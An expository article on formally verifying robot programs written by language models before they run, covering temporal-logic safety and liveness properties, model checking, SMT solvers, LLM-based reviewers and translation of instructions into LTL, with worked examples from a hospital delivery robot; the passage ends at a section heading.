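# Formal verification of language-model-written programs for mobile robots before they run

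## Robot programs written by language models and what it means to verify them

Formal verification uses mathematics to decide whether a system obeys a stated rule in every situation that a model of the system allows. Chip designers and railway engineers have relied on it for decades. More recently, it has been applied to robot programs written by large language models. A language model can turn a request such as "take this parcel to room 12" into a program to do it. The program calls skills, which are ready-made functions such as "go to a place", "stop" or "is a person ahead?", and the robot's own software carries them out. Verifying such a program means deciding, before it runs, whether it could ever break a safety rule.

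### How an instruction becomes a program

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the basic method in *Code as Policies*. The prompt contains hints, which are import lines naming the available functions, and examples, which are instructions written as comments, each followed by code that carries it out. The prompt ends with a new instruction, also written as a comment, and the model continues with new code. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", the model wrote a two-line loop that sets a sideways velocity of 0.1 as long as the object detector finds no apple. Code adds loops and numbers to a plan in plain sentences, and this helped. On long simulated tabletop tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for plans in ordinary language. The group also ran generated programs on a mobile robot in a real kitchen.

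Liang and colleagues' system inspected the code before running it. It rejected import statements, names that begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. These bans protect the computer but don't address the safety of a person standing in front of the robot, and the researchers conceded that "we cannot tell if a response will be correct a priori".

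*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the approach to robots that run errands in buildings. Its tool, CodeBotler, gives the language model eight skills: find the current location, list the rooms, check whether something is in the room, go somewhere, ask, say, pick up and put down. When the program reaches `go_to("lobby")`, CodeBotler uses ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, to send the goal "lobby" to the navigation software, which drives the robot there. A program that can act only through these eight functions is much easier to model, and so to verify, than one that can do anything Python allows.

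Hu and colleagues also tested five language models on 16 errands, each worded in five ways. Some programs crashed, and some sent the robot to rooms that did not exist. Others finished without an error but did the wrong thing. The phrase "come back and tell me" most often caused mistakes, because many programs never stored the starting point and so could not send the robot back to it.

Those models were from 2023. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places the next change in 2026, when general-purpose coding agents began to work on robots. A coding agent is a language model with access to a computer, which writes a program, runs it, reads the result and revises the program. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a four-legged robot while a researcher did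 little more than plug in the laptop and approve commands. It finished four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. In August 2025, the same tasks had taken one human team 181 minutes with help from an older Claude model and another team 361 minutes without it. The new model still could not make the robot fetch a ball on its own. The 2025 trial also showed why safety rules matter, because a runaway robot nearly rammed one of the teams.

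*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 456 hard tasks with simulated robots. The best, GPT-6 Astra in the Codex software, solved 34% when limited to the robot's sensors. The agents could issue commands one at a time, write a program, or train a separate controller. They mostly issued single commands when the simulation paused for them and mostly wrote programs when it kept running. This difference matters for verification because a program, as Li and colleagues point out, specifies in advance when the robot will branch and what it will repeat. A string of single commands is produced only as the robot moves, so there is nothing to verify beforehand.

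### A delivery robot and five steps

Suppose a coding agent writes this loop for a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. (The lines that end the trip on arrival make no difference here.)

```
while True:
    if person_ahead():
        stop()
    drive()
```

The loop stops the robot if a person is ahead, and then makes it drive. The last line does not depend on the `if`, so the robot stops and a moment later drives, even when the person is still there. The fault is easy to overlook because the loop does include a check for a person.

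Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, got this kind of code from the model GPT-4o-mini. They had asked for a right turn at an intersection by a Jackal, a small wheeled outdoor robot, and the program stopped for a pedestrian and then sent a velocity without looking again. A second program, which came from the same request with a different random seed, had no such fault. To tell the two apart before either one ran, they went through five steps:

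1. Write the program. The language model receives the task and the list of skills, and returns code.
2. State the specification, which is the safety rule in a formal language, so that a machine can decide whether a model obeys it. For the delivery robot: whenever a person is ahead at one step, the program issues no drive command at the next. Yang and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold when.
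3. Build a model. An algorithm converts the code into a finite diagram of what the program can do and joins it to a description of what the surroundings may do.
4. Check the model against the specification.
5. Run or repair. A program that passes goes to the robot. If it fails, the tool returns a run that breaks the rule, which helps a person or the language model to produce a better program.

The delivery loop is small enough to work through by hand. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each step, and the loop needs three: "person ahead", "stop command issued" and "drive command issued". Let one step pass with each skill call. A trace then lists the propositions that are true, step by step, in one possible run. Here are the beginnings of two:

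| Step | Skill call | The person leaves | The person stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `person_ahead()` | person ahead | person ahead |
| 2 | `stop()` | stop command issued | person ahead, stop command issued |
| 3 | `drive()` | drive command issued | person ahead, drive command issued |

If the person leaves, the program obeys the rule. Someone is ahead at step 1, and the program stops at step 2. The way is clear by then, so the rule allows driving at step 3. If the person stays, someone is still ahead at step 2, and the program violates the rule by driving at step 3.

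Covering every trace at once requires an automaton, a finite set of states and transitions that represents what the program can do. Three states are enough here: look, stop and drive. The program moves from look to stop if a person is ahead and to drive if not. It always moves from stop to drive, and from drive back to look. Verification also requires a description of the surroundings. Yang and colleagues choose a very permissive one, in which any combination of sensor readings can follow any other, so a person may appear, stay or vanish at any step. Three program states and two possibilities for the person make six combined states.

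A model checker is a tool that explores every run of such a finite model. There are infinitely many runs, but they only ever pass through the same six combined states, and so the search comes to an end. Here it finds that "stop, with a person ahead" leads to "drive", and it returns the trace in which the person stays. That trace is a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the specification. On the Jackal's program the checker found much the same thing, a further pedestrian who arrives after the stop. The repair takes one extra line:

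```
while True:
    if person_ahead():
        stop()
    else:
        drive()
```

The only change to the automaton is that the transition from stop now leads back to look. No combined state with a person ahead leads to drive any more, and the program passes verification.

When a rule involves quantities, an SMT solver such as Z3 is often more convenient. It decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together. Suppose the robot sets its speed (in metres per second) to half its distance from the person (in metres), and the rule allows at most 0.3 metres per second within one metre. The engineer uses the solver to look for a violation, which must satisfy three constraints: the distance is at most 1, the speed is half the distance, and the speed is above 0.3. The solver finds that all three hold at a distance of 0.8 metres and a speed of 0.4, a counterexample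 that shows the program is unsafe. If the robot instead set its speed to a quarter of the distance, its speed within one metre could never exceed 0.25. The constraints would then contradict one another, which proves that no violation exists. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Li et al., 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that uses a solver to verify a contract for each task. The contract contains conditions that must always hold, conditions for starting an action and conditions for aborting it.

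A verification method is sound if it never passes a program whose real behaviour, within the stated assumptions, breaks the specification. Suppose a model of the corridor assumes that people always step aside once the robot has stopped. The model then excludes the trace in which the person stays, so the faulty loop passes. The method is unsound if that assumption is unstated. Stating it makes the verdict correct, but of little use in a corridor where people linger. A sound method can also reject correct programs, which is a nuisance but does less harm. For example, a crude model that ignored the answer from `person_ahead()` would reject even the repaired loop, because it would include runs in which the robot sees a person and drives anyway.

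Yang and colleagues write that their check covers all possible scenarios, including edge cases, but this can only mean all scenarios in the model. Li and colleagues are more careful, writing that the guarantees are precise but hold only relative to the specification and a model of the system.

### Tests and simulations

Testing means running the program and looking at what happens, and it can closely resemble verification. Hu and colleagues run each program in a symbolic simulator, which tracks rooms, objects and people but doesn't model physics, and check the resulting traces against temporal-logic rules like those a model checker uses. Their method differs from verification in how many runs it examines. For example, the errand of polling every office about snacks has four starting worlds. To screen programs before they reach a robot, they simulate each one five times in randomly drawn worlds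 and request a new program if any run ends in an error.

Such a screen is good at catching crashes and impossible actions. It would do worse on the delivery loop, even with the right safety rule added. If the person stays put in one encounter out of ten, five simulated encounters will all miss the fault with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. More runs lower that probability but never to zero, while the model checker finds the fault however rare it is.

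Unlike proofs, tests need no formal model. They also show whether the robot does its job, which a safety rule usually leaves out. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies a rule against driving at people. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Bafghi and Raissi (2026) let an agent repair navigation code against structured test suites in simulation, and the resulting controllers were considerably more reliable than those from a single attempt.

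A physics simulator also models properties that a six-state automaton lacks, such as weight and friction, so it may reveal that a robot keeps sliding after the stop command. But it still produces only one run at a time. In *RoboCritics* (2026), automatic critics check the trajectory from each run of a generated program for problems such as moving parts that come close enough together to pinch someone. A clean report applies only to that trajectory. The simulator can also model the world inaccurately. Li and colleagues cite one system whose programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 trials on the real robot.

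### A second language model as reviewer

The simplest check is to ask another language model whether the code is safe. *How Can LLMs and Knowledge Graphs Contribute to Robot Safety?* (Althobaiti, Ayala and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety layer of this kind for a simulated drone. One GPT-4o model writes the code. A second, fine-tuned on 100 labelled snippets, reads the code alongside Australian drone rules (stay below 120 metres, keep 30 metres from people) and labels it SAFE or UNSAFE, and only code labelled SAFE runs.

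Althobaiti and colleagues tested the reviewer on 80 code snippets, half of them unsafe. It passed 12 of the 40 unsafe snippets and blocked 12 of the 40 safe ones. An ordinary GPT-4o with the same rules in its prompt blocked no safe snippets but passed 24 unsafe ones. Neither version made errors on the altitude limit or the distance to objects, so all of these mistakes involved the rules about people. The results do not support the authors' conclusion that their layer can ensure that drones obey the regulations, because it passed 30% of the unsafe snippets.

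The results from 80 snippets give a rough estimate of how often the reviewer errs on code that resembles the test set. A 2026 model would very likely make fewer mistakes, but there would still be no stated assumptions under which its SAFE verdict must be true, and nobody could say which runs it had considered.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses more formal tools, so it is easier to mistake for formal verification. It reviews lists of household actions, not code. A language model first translates the task into a temporal-logic formula, and a software library confirms that the formula is well formed. The language model then examines each action alongside the neighbouring steps and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to add a missing one. No model checker compares the plan with the formula. In the paper's tea-making example, the formula requires only that heating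 the water, adding the tea and serving each happen at some time, so a plan that serves the tea first would satisfy it. The formula also had little effect on the results. Removing it lowered similarity to a reference plan only from 0.183 to 0.178, while removing the language model's review lowered it to 0.072.

That review is still useful. In the tea example, it detects that no step puts tea in the cup, which a model checker would catch only if someone had written a rule for it. But the corrected plans still lacked about ten actions each, on average, compared with the reference, so VerifyLLM at best improves a plan without ensuring that it is complete.

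A reviewing model may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the program, and in the drone system both were versions of GPT-4o. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model critiquing its own work can justify the unsafe plans it generates, and concludes that checking by language model "lacks formal soundness guarantees". It also describes an approach that avoids this problem. The language model writes its code in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, and adds the conditions that should hold before and after each function runs. The verifier then accepts or rejects the code without relying on the language model's judgment.

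## The kinds of safety property that can be checked

The delivery robot's rule, that no drive command follows a step with a person ahead, is a safety property. In formal verification, this term describes how a rule can fail, regardless of how much harm a violation would cause. How a rule can fail determines how a checker searches for a violation.

### Safety and liveness

A property is the set of traces that obey some rule. The theory treats traces as infinitely long, which suits a program that loops forever. For a program that ends, *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the trace infinite by repeating the final state forever. A finite run is a bad prefix if every way of continuing it violates the property. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a safety property as one for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix.

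The counterexample for the faulty delivery loop is a bad prefix of three steps. After the first two steps, a program could still satisfy the rule by looking again at step 3. If it issues a drive command there instead, it breaks the rule permanently, even if the robot never moves again. Alpern and Schneider describe the "bad thing" in a safety property as irremediable, and as happening at an identifiable point.

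A safety property can forbid behavior that isn't dangerous. One of the seven specifications Yang and colleagues list for their robots forbids a stop command right after a step with a stop sign but no pedestrian or car in view. The rule is presumably meant to prevent pointless waiting, but it is still a safety property because a single forbidden stop completes a bad prefix.

"The parcel is eventually delivered" is a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one that every finite run can still go on to satisfy, so only an infinite run can violate it. A robot that has wandered for three hours has not violated it, because it might deliver the parcel in the next minute.

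Some rules combine safety and liveness. "Stay out of the kitchen until you have been disinfected" has a safety part, which forbids entering the kitchen before disinfection, and a liveness part, which requires disinfection to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. The safety part allows every trace without a bad prefix, and the liveness part excludes any of those traces that still break the rule.

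To refute a safety property, a checker only has to find a reachable bad prefix, which serves as the counterexample. For other properties, as Kupferman and Vardi explain, it has to find a bad cycle, a loop the system could repeat forever without doing what the rule requires.

### Reading a formula in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions, the ordinary logical connectives and a few operators for time. Each formula is true or false at each step of a trace.

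| Formula | Read as | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false at that step |
| p ∧ q | p and q | both are true at that step |
| p ∨ q | p or q | at least one is true at that step |
| p → q | if p, then q | p is false or q is true |
| X p | next p | p is true at the following step |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at that step or a later one |
| G p | always p | p is true at that step and every later one |
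| p U q | p until q | q is true then or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q is true, or p stays true forever |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step, and a program satisfies a formula if all its traces do. The order of the symbols matters, because G ¬epoxy means that the robot is never on the epoxy floor, while ¬G epoxy means only that it is off the epoxy floor at least once. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) mistakenly prints ¬G epoxy in an example where the robot should avoid that floor.

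The delivery robot's rule is G(person → X ¬drive), and it reads as follows:

- G: at every step of the run, so the rule covers the hundredth encounter as well as the first,
- person →: if a person is ahead at that step (if nobody is, the rule requires nothing),
- X: then at the next step, and only that one,
- ¬drive: the program issues no drive command. It may stop, look again or speak.

Yang and colleagues paraphrase their version as never publishing a velocity when a pedestrian is ahead. That paraphrase better fits a different formula, G ¬(person ∧ drive), which forbids any step with both a person ahead and a drive command. No program that ever drives can satisfy this apparently simpler and stricter formula in a model where a person may appear at any step.

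The repaired delivery loop shows why. The program looks, finds the way clear and issues a drive command one step later. The model allows a person to appear at exactly that step, so the checker reports a violation. Another look before driving would not help, because a person could still appear at the step after it. Only programs that never drive pass. A program can satisfy the version with X, which requires it to react to a reading it already has.

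Whether a program can satisfy a formula depends on what counts as a step. So far, each skill call has taken one step, so the reading and the command fall at different steps. In other models, a controller reads its sensors and chooses its command within one step, which makes a same-step rule reasonable. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for a mine rover, G(person → hold), which requires the rover to hold still at every step at which a person is nearby. Tumova and colleagues mention other conventions, in which a step passes whenever some proposition changes, whenever the robot enters a new cell of its map, or at fixed intervals of time.

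The next-step rule is also sensitive to harmless-looking edits. Suppose someone makes the repaired loop more polite, so that the robot announces itself before it drives:

```
while True:
    if person_ahead():
        stop()
    else:
        say("Robot coming through")
        drive()
```

A person can now appear during the announcement, just before the drive command, so the program fails the check. The rule effectively requires the look to be the last call before every drive command. This is sensible because announcements take time.

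### The robot that never moves

A motionless robot satisfies the rule against driving at people. A program that issues no commands also passes all seven of Yang and colleagues' specifications, because each one forbids some command under some condition. The claim in Computer Things, a programming newsletter, that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties is slightly too strong, since a robot parked across a fire door breaks a rule against blocking it.

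Safety test results can mislead in the same way if they are read without task completion rates. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran household agents in a simulator and checked their behaviour against temporal-logic rules. Of the nine model entries, Gemma-3-27B had the highest share of safe runs, at 77.3%, but it completed the task in only 30.5% of runs and was both safe and successful in 15.6%. GPT-5.5 was safe less often, at 67.3%, but was both safe and successful in 51.7%.

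Progress therefore needs its own specification, such as F delivered, and it is harder to verify than it looks. For example, F drive requires only that the delivery robot drives at least once. The repaired loop fails it because the model allows a person to stay in the way forever, and the counterexample is a cycle in which the program repeatedly looks and stops. This is not really a fault in the program, so the engineer adds an assumption about the surroundings. The assumption has to be that the way is clear at infinitely many of the steps at which the program looks, and the loop then passes. Assuming only that the way is clear infinitely often, which gives GF ¬person → F drive, is not enough, because the person could step aside every time the program issues a stop command and be back every time it looks.

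### Tasks that finish: co-safe LTL

Many robot errands are complete at some point, and co-safe LTL, a part of LTL, suits them well. A property is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it begins with a good prefix, meaning a finite run whose every continuation satisfies the property. F delivered is co-safe because once the parcel has arrived, the property holds whatever happens later. GF charger, or "return to the charger again and again", is a liveness property but not a co-safe one, because no finite run is enough to satisfy it.

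Tools ensure that a formula is co-safe by restricting its grammar. *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2026), which uses such formulas for teams of robots, excludes G and allows ¬ only directly before an atomic proposition. Without the restriction on ¬, G p could still be written as ¬F ¬p. Every formula that remains can be converted into a finite automaton, and the task is complete when the automaton reaches an accepting state. This is convenient for planners, and *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) uses co-safe formulas for farm missions.

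Even short formulas of this kind can allow more than their author intended. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) discusses a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office). A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. Ruling that out takes a second condition, ¬office U kitchen.

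Co-safe LTL leaves out "always", so it cannot state a "never" rule. A robot that has stayed out of the kitchen so far could still enter at the next step, so G ¬kitchen has no good prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the general result for software that monitors a run as it happens: any safety property that can be violated has a bad prefix, and any co-safe property that can be satisfied has a good one. A monitor can therefore detect when a robot breaks a "never" rule, but it cannot confirm that the robot will always keep it.

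The closest co-safe substitute for a permanent ban on entering the kitchen is ¬kitchen U delivered, which keeps the robot out of the kitchen until the parcel arrives but does not cover the trip back to the charger. The formula also requires delivery, so a robot that breaks down in the corridor violates it even if it never entered the kitchen. When a robot has both errands and prohibitions, it is better to write a co-safe formula for the errand and a separate safety formula for the prohibition.

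### Six kinds of rule for mobile robots

Robot developers seem to need only a modest range of formulas. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and derived 22 patterns from them, each with a template in temporal logic. The patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications from development tools and research papers. They cover movement and the actions that go with it, but they use no clocks or measured quantities, so they don't cover the last two rows of this table.

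| Kind | Rule for the delivery robot | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Stay inside the fence | G inside_fence |
| Guard | Navigate only when localised | G(¬localised → X ¬navigate) |
| Next-step response | Do not drive right after detecting a person | G(person → X ¬drive) |
| Ordering rule with memory | Never enter the kitchen after the isolation ward | G(ward → G ¬kitchen) |
| Numeric range | Within 1 m of a person, move at 0.3 m/s or less | G(distance ≤ 1 → speed ≤ 0.3) |
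| Timed rule | Within half a second of a person coming that close, be almost still | G(distance ≤ 1 → F[0, 0.5] speed ≤ 0.05) |

All six are safety properties. Those in plain LTL can be checked with a quick test, which Kupferman and Vardi credit to Sistla. The formula is first rewritten so that ¬ appears only before atomic propositions. If its only temporal operators are then G and X, it is a safety formula.

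An invariant is the simplest kind of safety property because whether a state obeys it doesn't depend on earlier states. Staying inside the fence is a much better invariant than G ¬(person ∧ drive), because only the robot's own movement can take it outside the fence, whereas a person can walk up at any moment. Invariants can also combine propositions, as in one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, where a microwave must never be on with metal inside.

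A guard states what must be true before an action starts. "Localise before navigating" can be read in two ways. The formula in the table requires the robot to know its position just before every navigation command. If someone moves the robot, "localised" becomes false and the robot can't navigate until it has localised itself again. The alternative, ¬navigate W localised, is permanently satisfied after the robot has localised itself once.

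Guards raise the same question about steps as the rule about people. Yang and colleagues let an indoor robot ask someone to load a backpack only if both a person and the backpack are in the room, and they write this as a same-step rule, G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask). The checker found a fault that testing could easily miss: if a person says no and walks off with the backpack, the program asks the next person to load it without checking that it is still there. Taken literally, however, their permissive model of the surroundings would let the backpack vanish at the same step as the robot asks, so every program that ever asks should fail. They report that a second program passed, so presumably the model they ran treats the sensor reading and the question as one step. SafeGate's contracts avoid the problem by testing each guard in the state before the action.

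A next-step response can look much like a guard, and G(person → X ¬drive) could be read as either. The difference is clearer when the response is something the robot must do. G(person → X stop) requires a stop command right after every step with a person ahead. A program that issues no commands fails this rule, and so does the repaired delivery loop. If a person appears just as the loop issues a drive command, its next call is a look, so the stop comes one step after that at the earliest. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

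The rule about the isolation ward depends on the past. A robot outside the kitchen may enter only if it has never been in the ward. Its current position doesn't show this, so the checker needs an extra bit of state to record whether it has. Menghi and colleagues call this pattern future avoidance. As written, the rule permanently bans the robot from the kitchen after one visit to the ward. A hospital would more likely want G(ward → (¬kitchen W disinfected)), which lifts the ban once the robot is disinfected. With U in place of W, the formula would also require someone to disinfect the robot eventually, which the program cannot ensure. Checking a limit on visits also requires memory. "Enter this room at most three times" is a safety property whose bad prefix is complete at the fourth visit, while "enter this room at least three times" is co-safe.

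Plain LTL has no arithmetic, but a comparison can be put inside an atomic proposition. Schön and colleagues do this with low_battery, which is true when the rover's battery is below 30%. This works for a single threshold. With two, such as "distance below 1 m" and "distance below 2 m", a model checker treats the propositions as unrelated, so it includes the impossible case of a person who is closer than 1 m but not closer than 2 m, unless the model rules that out. An SMT solver excludes this case automatically because it works with the distance itself.

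Timed rules need a more expressive language than LTL, usually signal temporal logic (STL). Tumova and colleagues explain that STL formulas apply to continuously varying quantities, such as distance and speed, and that STL operators carry time intervals, so F[0, 0.5] means "at some time within the next half second". STL also gives a margin, called robustness. Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people, and its distances over a short run are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 metres. The margins are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and "always" takes the smallest, so the robot obeyed the rule with 0.1 metres to spare. A negative margin would mean a violation, and its size would show how bad the violation was. However, Tumova and colleagues note that verification is generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL, which means that no algorithm can settle every STL case.

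Adding a deadline can also turn a liveness property into a safety property. Zhan and colleagues count "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off" among their safety constraints. By the definition used here it is a liveness property, because however long the stove has been on, it could still be turned off later. Requiring that it be turned off within ten minutes makes the rule a safety property, with ten minutes of the stove being on as the bad prefix. A rule that sets a deadline for a delivery is also a safety property, and a robot that never moves will violate it. Schön and colleagues get a similar effect in plain LTL with clock propositions. After the mine rover places an explosive charge, a proposition such as deadline_60 must stay false until the rover has left the blast zone. The model then has to make that proposition true at the right time.

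### What each kind needs besides the program

The propositions in a rule matter more than the shape of its formula in determining whether a checker can decide it from the program text alone. If every proposition is a skill call or the result of one, the text is enough, because the checker can allow for any result from each call. All seven of Yang and colleagues' specifications are of this kind. The guard on navigation is too, provided that a skill reports whether the robot is localised.

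Checking rules about places usually requires a map. Suppose a program calls `go_to("ward")` and then `go_to("laundry")`. The program never names the kitchen as a destination, but it doesn't specify the route either. If the shortest way to the laundry leads through the kitchen, the robot still breaks the ordering rule. The checker therefore needs to include which rooms connect, and either the route the navigation software will take or an assumption that it might take any route. Checking the fence rule requires a map for the same reason.

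Safety properties that involve speeds, distances or times depend on the robot's dynamics, meaning how it moves in response to commands. The program's text may be enough to verify that it never requests more than 0.3 metres per second, which is worth checking, but not to determine how fast the robot goes down a ramp or how far it rolls after a stop command. The fence rule also depends on dynamics when the robot approaches the fence at speed, because a map does not include the robot's stopping distance.

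Zhan and colleagues similarly write that rules about states and order can often be checked on a plan, while fine physical detail requires a physics simulation, and timed rules require accurate timing that current household simulators lack. They checked plans in one simulator and full executions in another. Claude Opus 4.7 produced safe plans 91.9% of the time, but only 55.0% of its executions were safe. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 89.9% and 67.3%. The two tests used different tasks, so physics does not account for the whole drop. But some violations, such as leaving a phone where it could get wet or a lit candle too close to paper, depend on exactly where an object ends up, which the plan does not specify.

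## Where the formal specification comes from and whether it says what people meant

A model checker takes the specification as given. If an engineer types "kitchen" where the hospital meant "pharmacy", the checker may well produce a correct proof that the robot stays out of the kitchen. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, argue that the bottleneck in verification by AI agents has moved from how to prove things to what to prove. They cite a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, in which an agent proved that test programs for open-source libraries never crash. Each test program calls the library's functions in a single fixed order, so the proof covers only one way of using the library.

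An engineer can write the specification for a robot program, a system can assemble it from a library of known hazards, or a language model can translate it from plain words. Yang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. A few hand-written formulas can serve for every program a robot runs, so it is practical to review them carefully. But most people who send robots on errands can't write LTL, and an engineer can't foresee every errand, so a system has to turn an instruction like "take the samples to the lab, but not through the ward" into a formula when someone gives it.

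### Translating a sentence into a formula

Systems that translate natural language into temporal logic often separate the vocabulary from the logic. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, English, Simon and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to mark the words that refer to atomic propositions, then replace those words with placeholders. "Go to the ward and then the laundry" becomes "go to A and then B". Another model translates this into F(A ∧ F B), and putting the names back gives F(ward ∧ F laundry). The logic of "first this, then that" is the same in a hospital and on a farm, so the translating model needs fewer examples from each.

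Each step can go wrong. When English and colleagues had GPT-4o insert the placeholders, it also tidied the sentence and dropped the word "eventually", which matters a great deal in temporal logic. Their own model only labels the words that are there. During translation, the model can choose only symbols that the grammar allows next, which leaves at most 20 options at a time, compared with about 32,000 in an earlier system.

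This guarantees a grammatical formula, but not the right one. For the sample sentence "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room", English and colleagues give the formula F(red_room ∧ F green_room), which has no term for the box. Unless someone defines green_room to mean that the box is there, a robot that goes from the red room to the green room without touching the box satisfies the formula.

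Schön and colleagues define a correct translation as a formula satisfied by exactly the same traces as the intended one. Their translator answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place and which place that is, and assembles the formula from the answers instead of generating text. Every output is therefore well formed, but they can only estimate how often it is correct, using test sentences whose intended formula is already known. The fixed list of questions also limits what the translator can express. For example, an instruction might ban the robot from parking lot 2 each time it is at street 5, and lift the ban once it gets to house 4. The translator can't produce this formula if the list covers only simple visits and prohibitions, because the instruction nests one pattern inside another. For such sentences they use a slower translator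 that builds the formula symbol by symbol from the outermost operator inwards, so an early mistake carries over to everything inside it.

The propositions must also refer to the right things. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) includes a task with the proposition near[blue_ball :: isbelow(table)], which is true when the robot is near the blue ball under the table. If the vision software picks out a different ball, the robot can satisfy a correctly translated formula and still deliver the wrong object.

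### Taking a vote

Once the robot is in use, nobody has the intended formula to compare a translation with, so *SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, translates each command many times. A language model explains and rephrases the command in 20 ways, and a second model, fine-tuned for the purpose, writes 10 formulas for each. Software then groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, so that different ways of writing the same rule count together, and chooses the largest group.

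One example is the command "If you visit A, then in the next step you should visit B." Some rephrasings keep the condition, but another says to visit A first and B afterwards, which yields F(A ∧ F B). That formula requires a visit to A, which the command doesn't, and it doesn't require B to come at the next step. Most formulas in the example get the condition right, so this one loses the vote.

Wu and colleagues argue that a model with over 50% accuracy can give high confidence through majority voting. The arithmetic works if the votes are independent. Suppose five formulas are each correct with probability 0.7. At least three are correct with probability

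10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

The real figure would be a little higher, because wrong formulas often differ and so split the vote. But if all five formulas are wrong for the same 30% of commands, the vote is right 70% of the time, as often as a single formula. And if the model reads a command correctly only 40% of the time, and always misreads it in the same way, voting over five independent samples lowers the chance of a correct result to 32%.

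In Wu and colleagues' tests, voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm. On two sets of commands written by members of the public, accuracy with voting reached 96.6% and 96.0%. With 200 independent votes, each 88% likely to be correct, a wrong majority would practically never occur. So for the 2% of drone commands that still came out wrong, the model must have favoured a wrong formula, and more votes would not have helped.

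Using several different models may not help either. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six language models an ambiguous request to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" in Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six models wrote code that copied the file from the controlling machine to the remote one.

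### Having another model judge examples

Zuzuárregui and Carpin use separate models in different roles. Their planner turns a farmer's request into a mission for a field robot, and it works as follows:

1. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission. Another copy, which doesn't see the mission, writes a co-safe LTL formula for the same request. The two share only the number of tasks they found, because sharing more biased them towards each other.
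2. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, produces sample runs that satisfy the formula.
3. GPT-5, chosen because it comes from a different company, compares the sample runs with the original request. If it rejects them, the formula goes back for another attempt.
4. The model checker SPIN checks every run of the mission against the approved formula. If it finds a violation, the mission goes back.

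In one request, the robot must drive to the northernmost tree, take its temperature, and then take a carbon dioxide reading if the temperature is below 30°C or a thermal picture otherwise. With shorter names, the generated formula is north ∧ X(temperature ∧ X((cold ∧ X co2) ∨ (¬cold ∧ X picture))). Few farmers could check this formula, but far more could judge a sample run such as "go to the northernmost tree, take the temperature, low temperature, take a carbon dioxide reading". The planner can also have a person judge these runs instead of GPT-5.

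Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried each of 14 missions five times. They counted an attempt as a success if the models agreed, SPIN found no violation and the mission matched the user's intent. They counted a conflict if GPT-5 rejected the formula's sample runs or SPIN rejected the mission.

| Wording of the request | Missions | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
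| Explicit ("less than 30°C") | 5 | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit ("low") | 5 | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Farmers' own requests | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

That is 63 successes in 70 attempts. Six of the seven failures came from two implicitly worded missions. The perfect score on farmers' requests is less impressive than it looks because none of the requests contained an "if" and the researchers had chosen them from about 50 to suit what the robot could do.

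The planner catches real misreadings. One request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the runs it was shown, and the other model revised its formula. But in this automatic mode nobody asks the farmer what they meant, so the formula ends up with the meaning that GPT-5 rates most plausible.

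Sample runs can also look fine when the formula is too loose. A judge who sees only the run "kitchen, office" will approve F(kitchen ∧ F office), even though that formula allows "office, kitchen, office" too.

### Asking the person who gave the instruction

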